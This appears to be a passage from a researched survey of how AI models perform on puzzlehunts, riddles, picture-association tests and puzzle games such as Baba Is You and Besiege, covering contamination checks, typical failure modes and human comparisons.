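| o3 | 2025 | 14.2 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 7.7 | 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 4.5 | 24.6 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1.8 | 22.1 |
| Nine people who had taken an interest in puzzlehunts | | 44.4 | 51.7 |
| Nine people new to puzzlehunts | | 13.9 | 23.1 |

According to Li and colleagues, o3 scored 0 on most puzzles, meaning it missed even the first step. Since its average was about 40%, it must have got roughly 80% of the way through the others, so the hard part was finding the first step. One puzzle about musical notes uses binary code on the first line, Morse code on the second and flag signals on the third. o3 noticed the Morse code and applied it to everything, even when the result stopped making sense.

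The human figures rest on few attempts. Participants were of high-school or college age and had an hour for each of four puzzles. Each group made 36 attempts, of which the newcomers solved 5 and the enthusiasts 16. Five in 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 29%, so Gemini 3 Pro matches newcomers only approximately. Li and colleagues also credit experts with 100%, because the top teams at two Puzzled Pint venues regularly finish a set of five puzzles in one to two hours. That figure is hard to compare with the models' results because the models worked alone.

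Newer models do better. Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard covers 1,161 puzzles from eight sources, including Puzzled Pint. Claude Fable 5 leads with 39.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (37.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.8%), all from 2026. Epoch AI notes that models still score near zero on the hard part of the set, which comes from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt, and that most leaderboard results carry a contamination warning. Scale Labs published the complete dataset in July 2026, so contamination is now a greater concern for each new model.

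### Riddles that people wrote for each other

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger archive, the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. Members there post riddles, ciphers and logic problems whose answers they already know, then mark the reply that solves them. The researchers kept 23,777 of these puzzles, posted between 2014 and June 2026. In November 2026, they reported how nine models did on a shared set of 255 text-only puzzles. The models had no tools, so they couldn't search the web for the solutions.

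GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 66.1%. Many correct answers don't match the reference word for word, so a model judged about half of the answers that counted as correct. Using a different judge changed no score by more than 1.6 points.

All nine models solved a riddle about "the beginning of eternity" and "the end of time and space", whose answer is the letter E. All nine failed on the same 17 puzzles. Only three of those are plain riddles, although plain riddles are the most common kind of puzzle on the site. More are mathematical problems or puzzles that hide a message in how they present the text.

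Some of the 17 may be unfair. One is a riddle about something that is gone before you know it and yet goes on and on. The official answer is pi, or pie, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both answered "time", which fits just as well. The site tags the puzzle "mathematics", which would have steered a human solver toward pi, but the models got only the title and the text. One of the researchers estimated that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer, which would be about 13 of the 255.

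The people who post the puzzles often add hints, which the models were given for the scores above. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the hinted puzzles fell by 10.5 points and Opus 5.5's by 15. On puzzles with two or more hints, both scores fell by about 25 points. There were fewer than 20 such puzzles, but the drop suggests that the models, like people, often need help working out what a puzzle requires.

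### Three pictures and one word

The Remote Associates Test, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, gives a person three words and asks for a fourth that links them. For example, "club" links sandwich, golf and house. *CREATE* (Yang, Jangra and Muresan, 2026) replaces the words with photographs. In one of its puzzles, the photographs show a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, and the answer is "cocktail", because all three are also names of drinks. The solver has to look past the objects and think of their names.

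The October 2026 study recruited 25 people through university mailing lists and had each attempt 16 puzzles from a set of 80, with three guesses per puzzle. On average they solved 22.8%, or 16.5% if only the first guess counts. Four people solved none, and the best solved 12. Five people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it for 70% of the puzzles.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5% of the 80 puzzles when simply asked to name the shared concept, and none of the other ten models passed 12.5%. Opus 5.5 rose to 52.5% when the prompt explained the test and told it to look for a second meaning of each word. That prompt is close to a control in which the model is given the rules, so the gain shows how much of the difficulty lay in not knowing what kind of puzzle it was. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved, from 7.5% to 23.8%, but five of the weaker models did worse with the longer prompt.

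People and models also failed differently. People gave up on 37.5% of the puzzles, about half the time without guessing. The models always answered, and they tended to settle on the first superficial link they found. Of their wrong answers, 22.8% described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 8.9% of people's wrong guesses. One model answered "Denmark" for pictures of a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw, which all point to pastries. Opus 5.5 described the cocktail pictures as "Things that are green".

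The comparison is a little unfair because the models' prompt asked for an answer, while people had the option to stop. Still, "Denmark" accounts for only one of the three pictures, which a solver would have noticed by checking it against the other two. The same habit of answering without checking led models in the cup puzzles to name one cup when their own notes listed two.

### How much is recall

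Li and colleagues tested o3 for contamination by asking it to reproduce the introductory text of 40 puzzles it had solved, and it reproduced none. This rules out word-for-word memory of the introductions but little else, because a model could remember that a puzzle's answer is FEEDBACK without being able to recite the puzzle.

Sharma and colleagues used dates instead. The archive contains 254 puzzles posted on or after 1 May 2026, and six of the nine models have a stated training cutoff (the date their training data ends) before that day. The other three, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, have a cutoff of June 2026, so their training data may include some of the new puzzles. If a model does much worse on puzzles it can't have seen, recall probably helped it with the older ones.

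The shared set of 255 includes 56 of the new puzzles and 163 from 2020 or earlier. The table gives the percentage solved in each group.

| Model | Released | Posted by 2020 | Posted since May 2026 | Drop (points) | New puzzles possibly in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6.0 | yes |
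| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 63.6 | 56.0 | 7.6 | no |
| Kimi K3 | mid-2026 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 10.1 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 7.7 | no |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 24.5 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 54.9 | 36.5 | 18.4 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 15.8 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 10.0 | no |

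Every model did worse on the new puzzles, but recall doesn't seem to explain the drop. Models that could have seen the new puzzles dropped by 15.4 points on average, compared with 10.6 for those that could not. If recall were the cause, the second group should have dropped more. The new puzzles may be harder, especially for weaker models.

The sample is also too small to settle the question. Sharma and colleagues put the standard error of each drop at about 8 points, so only the three largest drops are clearly larger than chance would produce. Two of those belong to Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, whose training data overlaps with the new puzzles. Sonnet 5 is therefore the only model with a clear drop that recall could explain. Testing all 254 new puzzles would have reduced the standard error to about 5 points, but two-thirds of them contain pictures in the question or the answer.

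Testing a model only on puzzles newer than its training cutoff can rule out that it remembered those particular puzzles, provided that the company states the cutoff correctly. It can't rule out that some are reposted variants of older puzzles, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also already know how such puzzles work. One of the site's own genres is the "Riley riddle", which describes the beginning, middle and end of a word in rhyme. A model that has read hundreds of them knows the method before it reads a new one, as do the site's regular members.

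GPT-6.1 Sol solved two-thirds of the puzzles that it cannot have seen, so recall of particular puzzles can't explain those answers. On the older puzzles, the best estimate is that recall adds no more than about 10 of the model's 77 points, give or take 16. It is unknown how much the model relies on familiar methods, and puzzlehunt solvers are supposed to work out the method themselves. Solving a new riddle by a familiar method produces a new answer but is only a modest case of invention.

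Writing new puzzles is a stronger safeguard against recall than picking recent ones. DiG-bench keeps most of its games private for the same reason. For *Visual Cipher Bench*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 puzzles, each consisting only of one to three line drawings and a request to submit an answer. The agents had an hour per puzzle and could write code, but had no internet access. In November 2026, the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 26.7%, and five models solved fewer than 1%. These low scores don't prove that higher scores elsewhere came from recall, because Hong and colleagues wrote the puzzles to be hard and did not measure how many of them people can solve.

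### Failing to see, or failing to think

A model that fails on a picture puzzle may have misread the picture or failed to make sense of it. Researchers try to tell which by replacing the picture, and the results depend heavily on what they replace it with.

| Puzzles | Model | Score with picture (%) | Replacement for the picture | Score without picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 32.5 | the three intended words | 90.0 |
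| 100 picture puzzles from Puzzling-Bench | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 54.5 | nothing | 31.6 |
| 100 picture puzzles from Puzzling-Bench | GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | 64.5 | nothing | 28.1 |
| Rebuses | o4-mini (April 2025) | 48.2 | a detailed caption | 41.1 |

Without the pictures in Puzzling-Bench, Opus 5.5 scored 24 points lower and GPT-6.1 Sol 35 points lower, counting only puzzles that the model completed both ways. So the two models do use the pictures, though the text is apparently enough for about a third of the puzzles. Removing the pictures is also another check on recall, because a model that had memorized a puzzle could often answer from the text alone. There is no sign of recall in GPT-6.1 Sol's results without the pictures, where it solved 31.6% of the newest puzzles and 25.5% of the oldest, but there were only 20 new puzzles.

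A rebus is a phrase in picture form, such as the word "head" printed above the word "heels". Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Puzzled by Puzzles*, gave models 432 of them and then replaced each image with a description. o4-mini lost 7 points, so the image helped it a little. It still failed on more than half of the rebuses with the descriptions, while expert solvers got 76%. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models were weak mainly at reasoning.

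CREATE seems to show the reverse, since every model gained at least 30 points when given the words instead of the photographs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' main limit is getting from the picture to the right word. But giving models the words removes some of the reasoning as well as the need to see. A photograph of a mouth could equally well be "smile", "teeth" or "lips", and only the answer, "river" (which also fits "bed" and "bank"), makes "mouth" the right choice.

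Another of their experiments supports this reading. When Opus 5.5 had to label a single photograph, its first label matched the intended word exactly only 21% of the time, partly because it tends to add detail. When it also saw the other two photographs of the puzzle with their intended words, it named the third correctly 88% of the time. The photograph was the same in both cases, so the model could already see what it showed but had lacked a reason to prefer one name over another.

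This doesn't fully explain one finding. In 146 attempts, models wrote down all three intended words from the photographs, but they found the link in only 26% of them. Given the same words as text, they found it 53% of the time. Yang and colleagues think the pictures interfere with linking the words. It may also matter that a model can't be sure its own words are right, as it can with words given in the question.

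Hong and colleagues most cleanly isolated the difficulty of finding the rule by supplying it and leaving the pictures unchanged. For ten puzzles, they wrote hints that stated the mechanism without revealing any of the answer. With these hints, accuracy across three models rose from 12.2% to 51.1%, and GPT-6 Astra's alone rose from 23.3% to 70%. On puzzles where the solver must infer a rule from examples, the three models went from 0% to 85.2%. Hints that only described how to represent the puzzle raised the three models' overall accuracy to just 16.7%, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

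The drawings were the same with and without the hint, so the models must have seen them well enough to apply the rule. GPT-6 Astra also solved 80% of the ten puzzles about folding, rotating and projecting shapes, where the drawings usually show what to do. In the PuzzleWorld study, Li and colleagues examined 30 failures by o3 and attributed 16 to spatial steps such as tracing a path through a grid. Models of late 2026 that can write code seem to have less trouble with such steps, though they were tested on different puzzles.

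So the strongest models mostly fail these puzzles because they don't find the right reading of what they see, as was the case for Gemini 3.1 Pro in DiG-bench. Hong and colleagues found that wrong answers usually came from agents that had a rule for some of the examples on the page and submitted an answer without testing the rule on the rest. One of their puzzles shows why this fails. It asks for a word that joins with both "horn" and "box", and SHOE and POST both work. Only a later clue, in which 15 words must form a closed loop (HORSE, SHOE, STRING, BEAN and so on), rules out POST.

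The main exception was logic and planning puzzles, where the three models scored only 22.2% even when they had the rule, often because they tried every combination instead of using the constraints to narrow the search.

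## The Incredible Machine and other puzzle games made for people

Once a puzzlehunt solver has found the rule, they have little more to do than write down the answer. In many puzzle games, the player also has to carry out the idea on the screen. The Incredible Machine 2, a computer game from the 1990s, deliberately makes this step elaborate. In each puzzle, the player does an ordinary job by arranging odd parts into a chain reaction.

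In one puzzle, the player has to power an electric mixer. A bowling ball drops onto a seesaw, which throws a cat towards a mouse in a wheel. The mouse runs away from the cat, the wheel turns a generator, and the generator powers the mixer. The player drags parts from a bin at the side of the screen into the playing area, then starts the machine to see whether it works. To solve the puzzle, the player has to realize that frightening the mouse will start the generator.

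In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (May 2026), Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein introduced VLATIM, a test built around The Incredible Machine, and concluded that current models fall "significantly short" of people.

### From naming a ball to running a machine

VLATIM has five parts, and each needs more skills than the one before:

1. In visual grounding, the model names an object in a screenshot or draws a box around objects that the prompt names.
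2. In domain understanding, it answers questions about the parts, such as which wall has the most friction or whether a ball is in the bucket.
3. In event reasoning, it explains or predicts a chain reaction, for example by saying what burst a balloon or marking where a bowling ball will land.
4. In manipulation, it works the mouse in the real game to place, move, flip, stretch or remove a part. The hardest of these tasks combine up to three such operations.
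5. In full puzzle solving, it receives the manual and the instruction "Solve the puzzle", and has to read the goal from the screen.

The table gives the scores out of 100 for the first four parts and the number of full puzzles solved.

| Model | Grounding | Understanding | Events | Manipulation | Full puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2 | 78.2 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 25.0 | 75.5 | 43.9 | 7.5 | 0 of 6 |
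| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.5 | 60.9 | 23.8 | 17.0 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 0 of 6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 18.9 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 0 of 6 |

The two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, knew the parts and predicted events far better than the others, but they were the worst at moving anything. Triebel and colleagues call them "Blind Strategists" because they made sensible plans and then clicked in the wrong place. Gemini sometimes wrote that it would correct its aim and then gave the same coordinates again. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, rarely misclicked, but it ignored parts of the manual and often failed to notice that it had finished. In some runs it kept going and wrecked a correct solution.

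The boxes were imprecise too. The test scores a box by the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that sits half a width to one side scores only a third. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini usually put their boxes near the object, but the overlap was very poor. Both rounded their coordinates to steps of one percent of the screen, but this moves a point by at most half a percent, so it can't explain clicks that landed well off the target.

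No model completed any task that combined several operations, such as placing a football above a torch's button and then moving an aquarium across the screen. The score of zero out of six on the full puzzles is therefore unsurprising, since each one requires several correct placements in a row.

### How far short of people?

Triebel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no people, and they invite others to run the comparison. "Significantly short" therefore rests on the assumption that people would do well, which is likely for a commercial game, but the size of the gap is unknown. The sample is also only six puzzles. Zero successes in six attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 40%, although the failures on the shorter combined tasks make a rate that high implausible.

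The five models were a weak sample of the models available in May 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini are the small, cheap versions of models from 2025, and two of the other three have only 7 billion parameters. The harness was also strict, keeping only the last five screenshots, limiting each reply to 400 characters and stopping after ten actions. If a model makes three drags to place parts, a hover and a click to flip one of them, and a click to start the machine, it has four actions left to fix whatever went wrong.

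More importantly for invention, VLATIM's puzzles are all designed to be solvable at the first attempt. It leaves out any that need repeated trials, such as aiming a cannon so that its ball lands in a pipe. The models also had a written description of each part, so they had no hidden rules to find and only had to build a solution from known parts. The results show that these models could not carry out a plan with a mouse. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models could think of a plan, because no model got far enough for its idea to decide the result.

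Researchers have tested people on similar puzzles, including those in the Virtual Tools game. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* proposes testing VLMs on physical puzzles that people have already been given in studies.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) is the closest measured comparison and includes two of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. For the study, a language model rebuilt 100 popular phone and computer games in simplified form, and people corrected the results. The study recruited 106 people online, who each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven VLMs, including the stronger GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games, with the software pausing the action every second to give them time to reason. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the top six did not differ reliably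 from one another.

The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, so scores near zero lower it sharply. Each game's score is a percentage of the human median, with a floor of 1. A hypothetical model that matched the median person on two-thirds of the games and scored nothing on the rest would get 100^(2/3) × 1^(1/3), or about 22. The tested models scored close to zero on 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human median on the others, so they were well behind people under any average.

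The models did worst on games that Ying and colleagues had rated as demanding in memory, planning or learning how the game's world works. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. But many of the games are action games, all use only the keyboard, and two minutes leaves little time to find an unexpected use for anything.

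### Clicking accurately and still getting stuck

By September 2026, precise clicking was no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Puzzle games provide better evidence. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 114 levels of six browser games, with no manual. The models saw screenshots and could only click, drag and press keys. The levels were grouped into 16 objectives, eight with ten levels each and the rest with fewer, and models had an hour for each objective.

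GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 16 objectives using only the mouse and keyboard. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which clicked accurately in VLATIM, completed none and cleared 5.5% of the levels. These games need less delicate mouse work than The Incredible Machine, where a player has to grab small handles on the parts, so Astra might still have trouble there. Nobody has published Astra's results on VLATIM.

The objective Astra failed is the hard version of Bolt Unscrew. Screws hold a pile of boards in place, and the player moves them one at a time into a few empty holes. A board comes off once no screw holds it. If a screw moves without freeing a board, it uses up an empty hole, and a player with no empty holes is stuck for good. The game doesn't indicate this, and further moves have no effect.

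The player has to discover that an empty hole matters more than a loose screw. Zhang and colleagues followed GPT-5.6 Sol through the first hard level. After three moves, Sol and a known solution had each removed four boards and had two empty holes left. The solution's next move freed three more boards and opened another hole. Sol filled its last holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still in place, and it took the same path in 10 of 12 retries. In 28 of 55 cases across the levels they examined, the agent's stated reason for the losing move was that a board would come off, so these were errors about the mechanism rather than misclicks.

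The researchers placed Sol on 24 boards that were already lost. In two-thirds of the runs, it attributed the rejected moves to missed clicks and tried other targets, although it had clicked correctly. It recovered by restarting or leaving the position in 8 runs, and in 23 when the prompt added that the board could no longer be won. The models in VLATIM also had the wrong explanation for why nothing happened on the screen, but they had misclicked and then repeated their coordinates.

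Restarting didn't give Sol a better plan. Of 45 recovered runs, 34 ended in a new dead end and none finished the level. Keeping a record of the failure made no difference either. Sol wrote 24 summaries of what had gone wrong, and none mentioned running out of holes.

In a control experiment, giving Sol a card stating each game's rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In DiG-bench, the same kind of help let Gemini 3.1 Pro win almost every game. The results probably differ because the DiG-bench games are short, while in Bolt Unscrew a player who knows that each screw needs a hole still has to foresee how ten moves will affect the supply of holes.

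One person supplied the human baseline and completed all 16 objectives, but 52 of their 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels reached a dead end, and the hard version took 2,500 clicks and 52 restarts. The person did change plans sooner than GPT-6 Astra on the fourth hard level, where both began by filling all four empty holes without freeing a board. The person then tried a different opening, removed 12 boards on the second attempt and finished on the third. Astra, which could also run code in this session, reached the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and finished on the eighth.

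In Nut and Bolt, a game about sorting coloured nuts, Astra was far more efficient than the human player. On the hardest level it needed 65 moves that changed the board, while the person needed 431 and started over 17 times. Every correctly sorted stack in this game is visible progress, which may explain why Astra did better here than in Bolt Unscrew, where the valuable thing is an empty space. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one player and a handful of Astra's runs.

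### Given the rules in writing

Text versions of puzzle games take both seeing and clicking out of the test. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, made more than 2,500 small games available to AI researchers. Hobbyists and professional designers wrote them in PuzzleScript, a language that Stephen Lavelle published in 2013. A rule in PuzzleScript describes a pattern and what it turns into. The box-pushing game Sokoban needs only one:

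`[> Player | Crate] -> [> Player | > Crate]`

When a player moves towards a crate in the next cell, the crate moves in the same direction. The games combine simple rules whose consequences can be hard to see.

Earle and colleagues tried language models on 12 of the games. Each model received the rules and a map drawn in text characters, and had 100 moves per attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini won every attempt at Slidings, a game about sliding boulders onto targets, and half of its Sokoban attempts, but the models won little else. They failed at a game in which the player only has to spell "cat" or "act", because some letters move when pushed and others when pulled. A program that tries all sequences of moves, shortest first, completely solved half the games.

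That comparison favours the program, which could examine up to a million positions in a copy of the game. The models had no record of their earlier moves and no way to undo one. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers say the results need updating. They collected human solutions as well, but their website stored only successful plays, so the data can't be used to work out how often people fail.

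They suggest a variant of Sokoban in which the player moves a crate forward by walking away from it. This would distinguish a model that reads the rules from one that plays Sokoban from memory. They did not test this variant, but other researchers have tested for the same weakness in a game whose rules the player can rewrite.

### Baba Is You

In Baba Is You, the player usually controls a small white animal called Baba. The rules of each level, such as WALL IS STOP or FLAG IS WIN, are written on the board in word blocks that Baba can push. If Baba breaks up WALL IS STOP, the walls no longer stop anything. The player can also form WALL IS YOU to control the walls.

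In an early level, Baba is shut in by walls. The player breaks up the rule WALL IS STOP, walks out, and can then win either by building FLAG IS WIN and walking to the flag or by building WALL IS WIN and touching the wall that had blocked the way. The second solution is a clearer example of finding a new use for a mechanism than most games offer.

In 2024, Cloos (2024), in *Baba Is AI*, reported that GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models failed dramatically at tasks that required changing and combining rules. One suspected cause is that words keep their usual meanings. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, measured this with 45 situations from the game in which a rule contradicts common sense. They gave a model the situation and compared the probabilities of two continuations:

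ΔP = P(word that follows the rule) − P(word that follows habit)

A negative number means that habit is stronger. With the rules in ordinary English, the largest Llama 3 model (70 billion parameters) had a ΔP of −0.18, worse than the 8-billion version. With the same rules written as code, its ΔP was +0.29. Xu and colleagues argue that a larger model has absorbed more text in which walls block people, and that code removes those associations from the word. This may be one reason why program-writing harnesses such as Twin and Schema help. But the experiment tested only next-word predictions from older models that had no chance to reason first, so it doesn't show how a model that plans and tries moves would behave.

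Newer models do far better at the game itself. In May 2026, the benchmark *Baba is Agent* gave eight models one try at each of the first eight levels, with 20 minutes per level. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five. In July, Migdał and Grabowski ran the same levels three times with each model for *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol won every time. Migdał and Grabowski note that Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the first level a year earlier.

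The next stage, The Lake, is harder. Migdał (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* that four models had solved 14 of the stage's 15 levels by August: Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models received the board as text and typed their moves, so these results show that they can reason about the rules when they don't need to see or click.

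Solutions to the game have been online for years, so recall is a serious concern. Migdał and Grabowski had Fable 5 read all 522 winning runs from their July tests for signs of it. The models often recognised the game, although the prompt never named it. They also tried to remember particular levels, but usually got them wrong. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was stuck on one level, it misidentified the level and applied the solution to a different one, which failed. A model recalled a walkthrough in only one winning run, and that walkthrough was for the wrong level.

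Such an audit finds only what a model writes down, and Fable 5 was checking its own wins along with the others. It did find a different kind of recall in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which remembered the general trick that an object that is both YOU and WIN wins immediately. A model that knows this has already learned one of the game's best surprises from other players, even if it has never seen the level. The solutions to most levels are probably new, but some of the ideas behind them may not be.

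For a human comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a recording of Vinny, a Twitch streamer who played the game on the day it came out. Vinny solved most of the Lake levels in under three minutes each and finished about four times faster than Fable 5 and 13 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. One experienced player is a weak baseline, and Vinny had the advantage of playing the levels in order, while the models started each one without having played the others. Vinny also solved Sunken Temple, the bonus level that no model has solved yet. In August, Migdał let Gemini 3.7 Flash work on it for four hours, at a cost of about $30, without success.

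## Designing machines and tools with BesiegeField and VLMgineer

The experiments below test the construction of machines for goals such as throwing a boulder as far as possible, and a physics simulator measures how well each design works. Unlike a level of Baba Is You, which has at least one solution that its designer had in mind, these tasks have no intended answer, because somebody might always build a better machine.

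In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use BesiegeField, their test environment based on Besiege, a computer game in which players build siege engines and vehicles from blocks, wheels, hinges and springs. They first described BesiegeField in October 2025, under a different title.

### Writing a machine as a tree

A Besiege save file lists the position and rotation of every part. If one number is slightly off, two parts that should touch don't, and the machine falls apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the models write a construction tree. The machine starts from one root block, and each line adds a part by naming its type, the existing part it attaches to, and the face it attaches to. For example, this line mounts a motor (type 22) on face 4 of part 8 and makes it part 10:

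`{"type": 22, "id": 10, "parent": 8, "face_id": 4}`

A program then works out the coordinates. A spring has two ends, so its line names two parents.

The format makes a large difference to whether models produce a readable file. When they had to write coordinates, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Scout produced no readable files in eight tries each. With the tree, o3 produced three, and Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Scout produced eight each.

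The models could use 27 types of part. In the Movement task, the score is how far the machine travels in the target direction. In the Throwing task, it depends on how far the boulder flies, and a wall around the building area stops a machine from carrying the boulder forward. The motors switch on according to a fixed schedule, so a model can't make up for a poor design with clever steering.

The full procedure uses several copies of the same model in different roles:

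1. Plan. One copy splits the machine into modules, such as a base and a throwing arm.
2. Build. Other copies write the tree one module at a time, in up to eight versions. A program discards versions with colliding or badly attached parts.
3. Inspect. Another copy reads the tree and looks for weaknesses before any simulation.
4. Simulate. The game runs the machine and reports distances, the boulder's position every 0.2 seconds and any broken parts. A copy of the model can then ask how particular parts moved.
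5. Revise. A last copy adds, removes or moves parts. A tree search tries several revisions and continues from the promising ones, normally for five rounds.

### Cars are easier than catapults

The table gives the scores after the last step. Each average covers only the one to eight machines that passed the validity checks for that model and task, so the averages are rough.

| Model (all 2025) | Movement, average | Movement, best | Throwing, average | Throwing, best |
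|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 41.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 28.4 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.6 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.9 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.0 | 15.0 | no valid machine | no valid machine |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.8 | 34.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 8.4 | 13.7 | no valid machine | no valid machine |
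| Llama 4 Scout | 0.5 | 0.5 | no valid machine | no valid machine |

GPT-5's poor results may be due more to the procedure than to the model. Without the planning step, its catapults averaged 7.5 and Kimi K2's averaged 11.3. Gemini's best catapult, which scored 22.0, also came from the version without a planner, although Gemini's average was lower in that version.

GPT-5 far outperformed most other models in *BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a separate test built on the same game but with a different building language and set of roles. Each model attempted every task 64 times. GPT-5 built a vehicle that moved far enough in 78% of attempts at the easiest level, compared with 17% for Claude 4. It also built a bridge that held its load in 86% of attempts, but this fell to 11% at the hardest level, which had a wider gap.

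The easiest vehicle task tells the model to build something with four wheels. The next level removes that instruction and adds a load to carry, and GPT-5's success rate fell to 23%. Because Xia and colleagues made both changes at once, the drop doesn't show how much the model relied on being told the design.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 57 adults from a university community, who watched a ten-minute video, practiced for 20 minutes and then had up to an hour and a half for one task. These beginners beat the AI agents at throwing and did about as well on average at transporting a heavy stone. An experienced Besiege player did far better, with flying machines that reached an average height of 256, compared with 31 for the best model's.

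Most of the models' failures were assembly errors, such as a wheel facing the wrong way, a part attached to the wrong parent, or a tower with no support. Often the written plan described a sensible mechanism but the tree did not match it. When other models received Gemini's plans, their machines looked more like catapults and often scored better, but still not as well as Gemini's.

A separate test suggests that the models struggle to fix machines because they often can't tell from the tree where the parts are. The models read the trees of faulty machines and had to name every pair of overlapping parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 42% of the pairs, o3 found 14% and Claude Opus 4 found 4%.

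### A catapult that threw backwards

Zhang and colleagues include a record of how Gemini 2.5 Pro designed one catapult. One copy of the model planned a wide base with a tower, and a motor to swing a long arm with a cup at the end. Other copies then built the machine. They laid a base of wooden blocks and stacked three more into a tower on its right side. They mounted a motor on top, attached a log to the motor as the arm, put a container on the end of the log and placed the boulder in it. The machine had 14 parts.

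The inspecting copy calculated the centre of gravity and generated a warning that a single unbraced column could not carry the weight. The simulated version had a new counterweight and two new springs running from the top of the tower to the base, but the tower was still one block thick.

In the simulation, the top block of the tower broke within 0.4 seconds. The target lay in the positive direction, but the catapult threw the boulder backwards, from −1.5 to −10.1 in under a second. The copy that read the results thought the springs had torn the tower apart.

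The revising copy removed the counterweight and both springs to reduce the force on the tower, and predicted a clean throw with no damage. It did not brace the tower, which the inspector had named as the weak point, and its analysis did not mention that the boulder flew the wrong way. The motor's mounting determines which way the arm turns, and the revision did not change it, so the revised machine might well have thrown the boulder backwards again. The published example ends with the prediction and includes no second simulation.

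As in Bolt Unscrew, the agent had a record of the failure and misread it.

### Almost no pictures

The nine models in the table worked from the tree, lists of coordinates and written reports of the simulation, without any images, so their scores don't measure visual ability. BuildArena's models also work through text.

Zhang and colleagues added one test with images, in which the OpenAI coding agent they call Codex 5.5 could choose to look at its machine. On Movement, images made almost no difference. The agent averaged 48.0 with them and 47.1 without, both well above Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Throwing, it averaged 5.9 with images and 1.4 without.

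The gain on Throwing is weak evidence that images help. The higher average comes from three machines and the lower one from six, and the best catapults scored nearly the same, at 6.6 and 6.4. The version with images was also ahead after the first step, before it had seen any. Images may help an agent notice that an arm points the wrong way, but this experiment is too small to show it.

### Training on the simulator's scores

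Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to build machines by trial and error. They first trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on 9,982 valid machines designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with Gemini's written reasoning. Then they had it design machines repeatedly and adjusted it towards the designs that scored well. Invalid machines scored zero. A catapult's score was the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its distance, but only if the boulder rose above three metres, which ruled out rolling it along the ground.

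After 400 rounds of training, the best of 50 vehicles travelled 45.7, up from 19.1, and the best of 50 catapults scored 7.1, up from 2.4. The average vehicle barely improved, from 5.0 to 5.1, and no more catapults were valid than before. The training is still useful to a designer who can simulate 50 machines and keep the best one.

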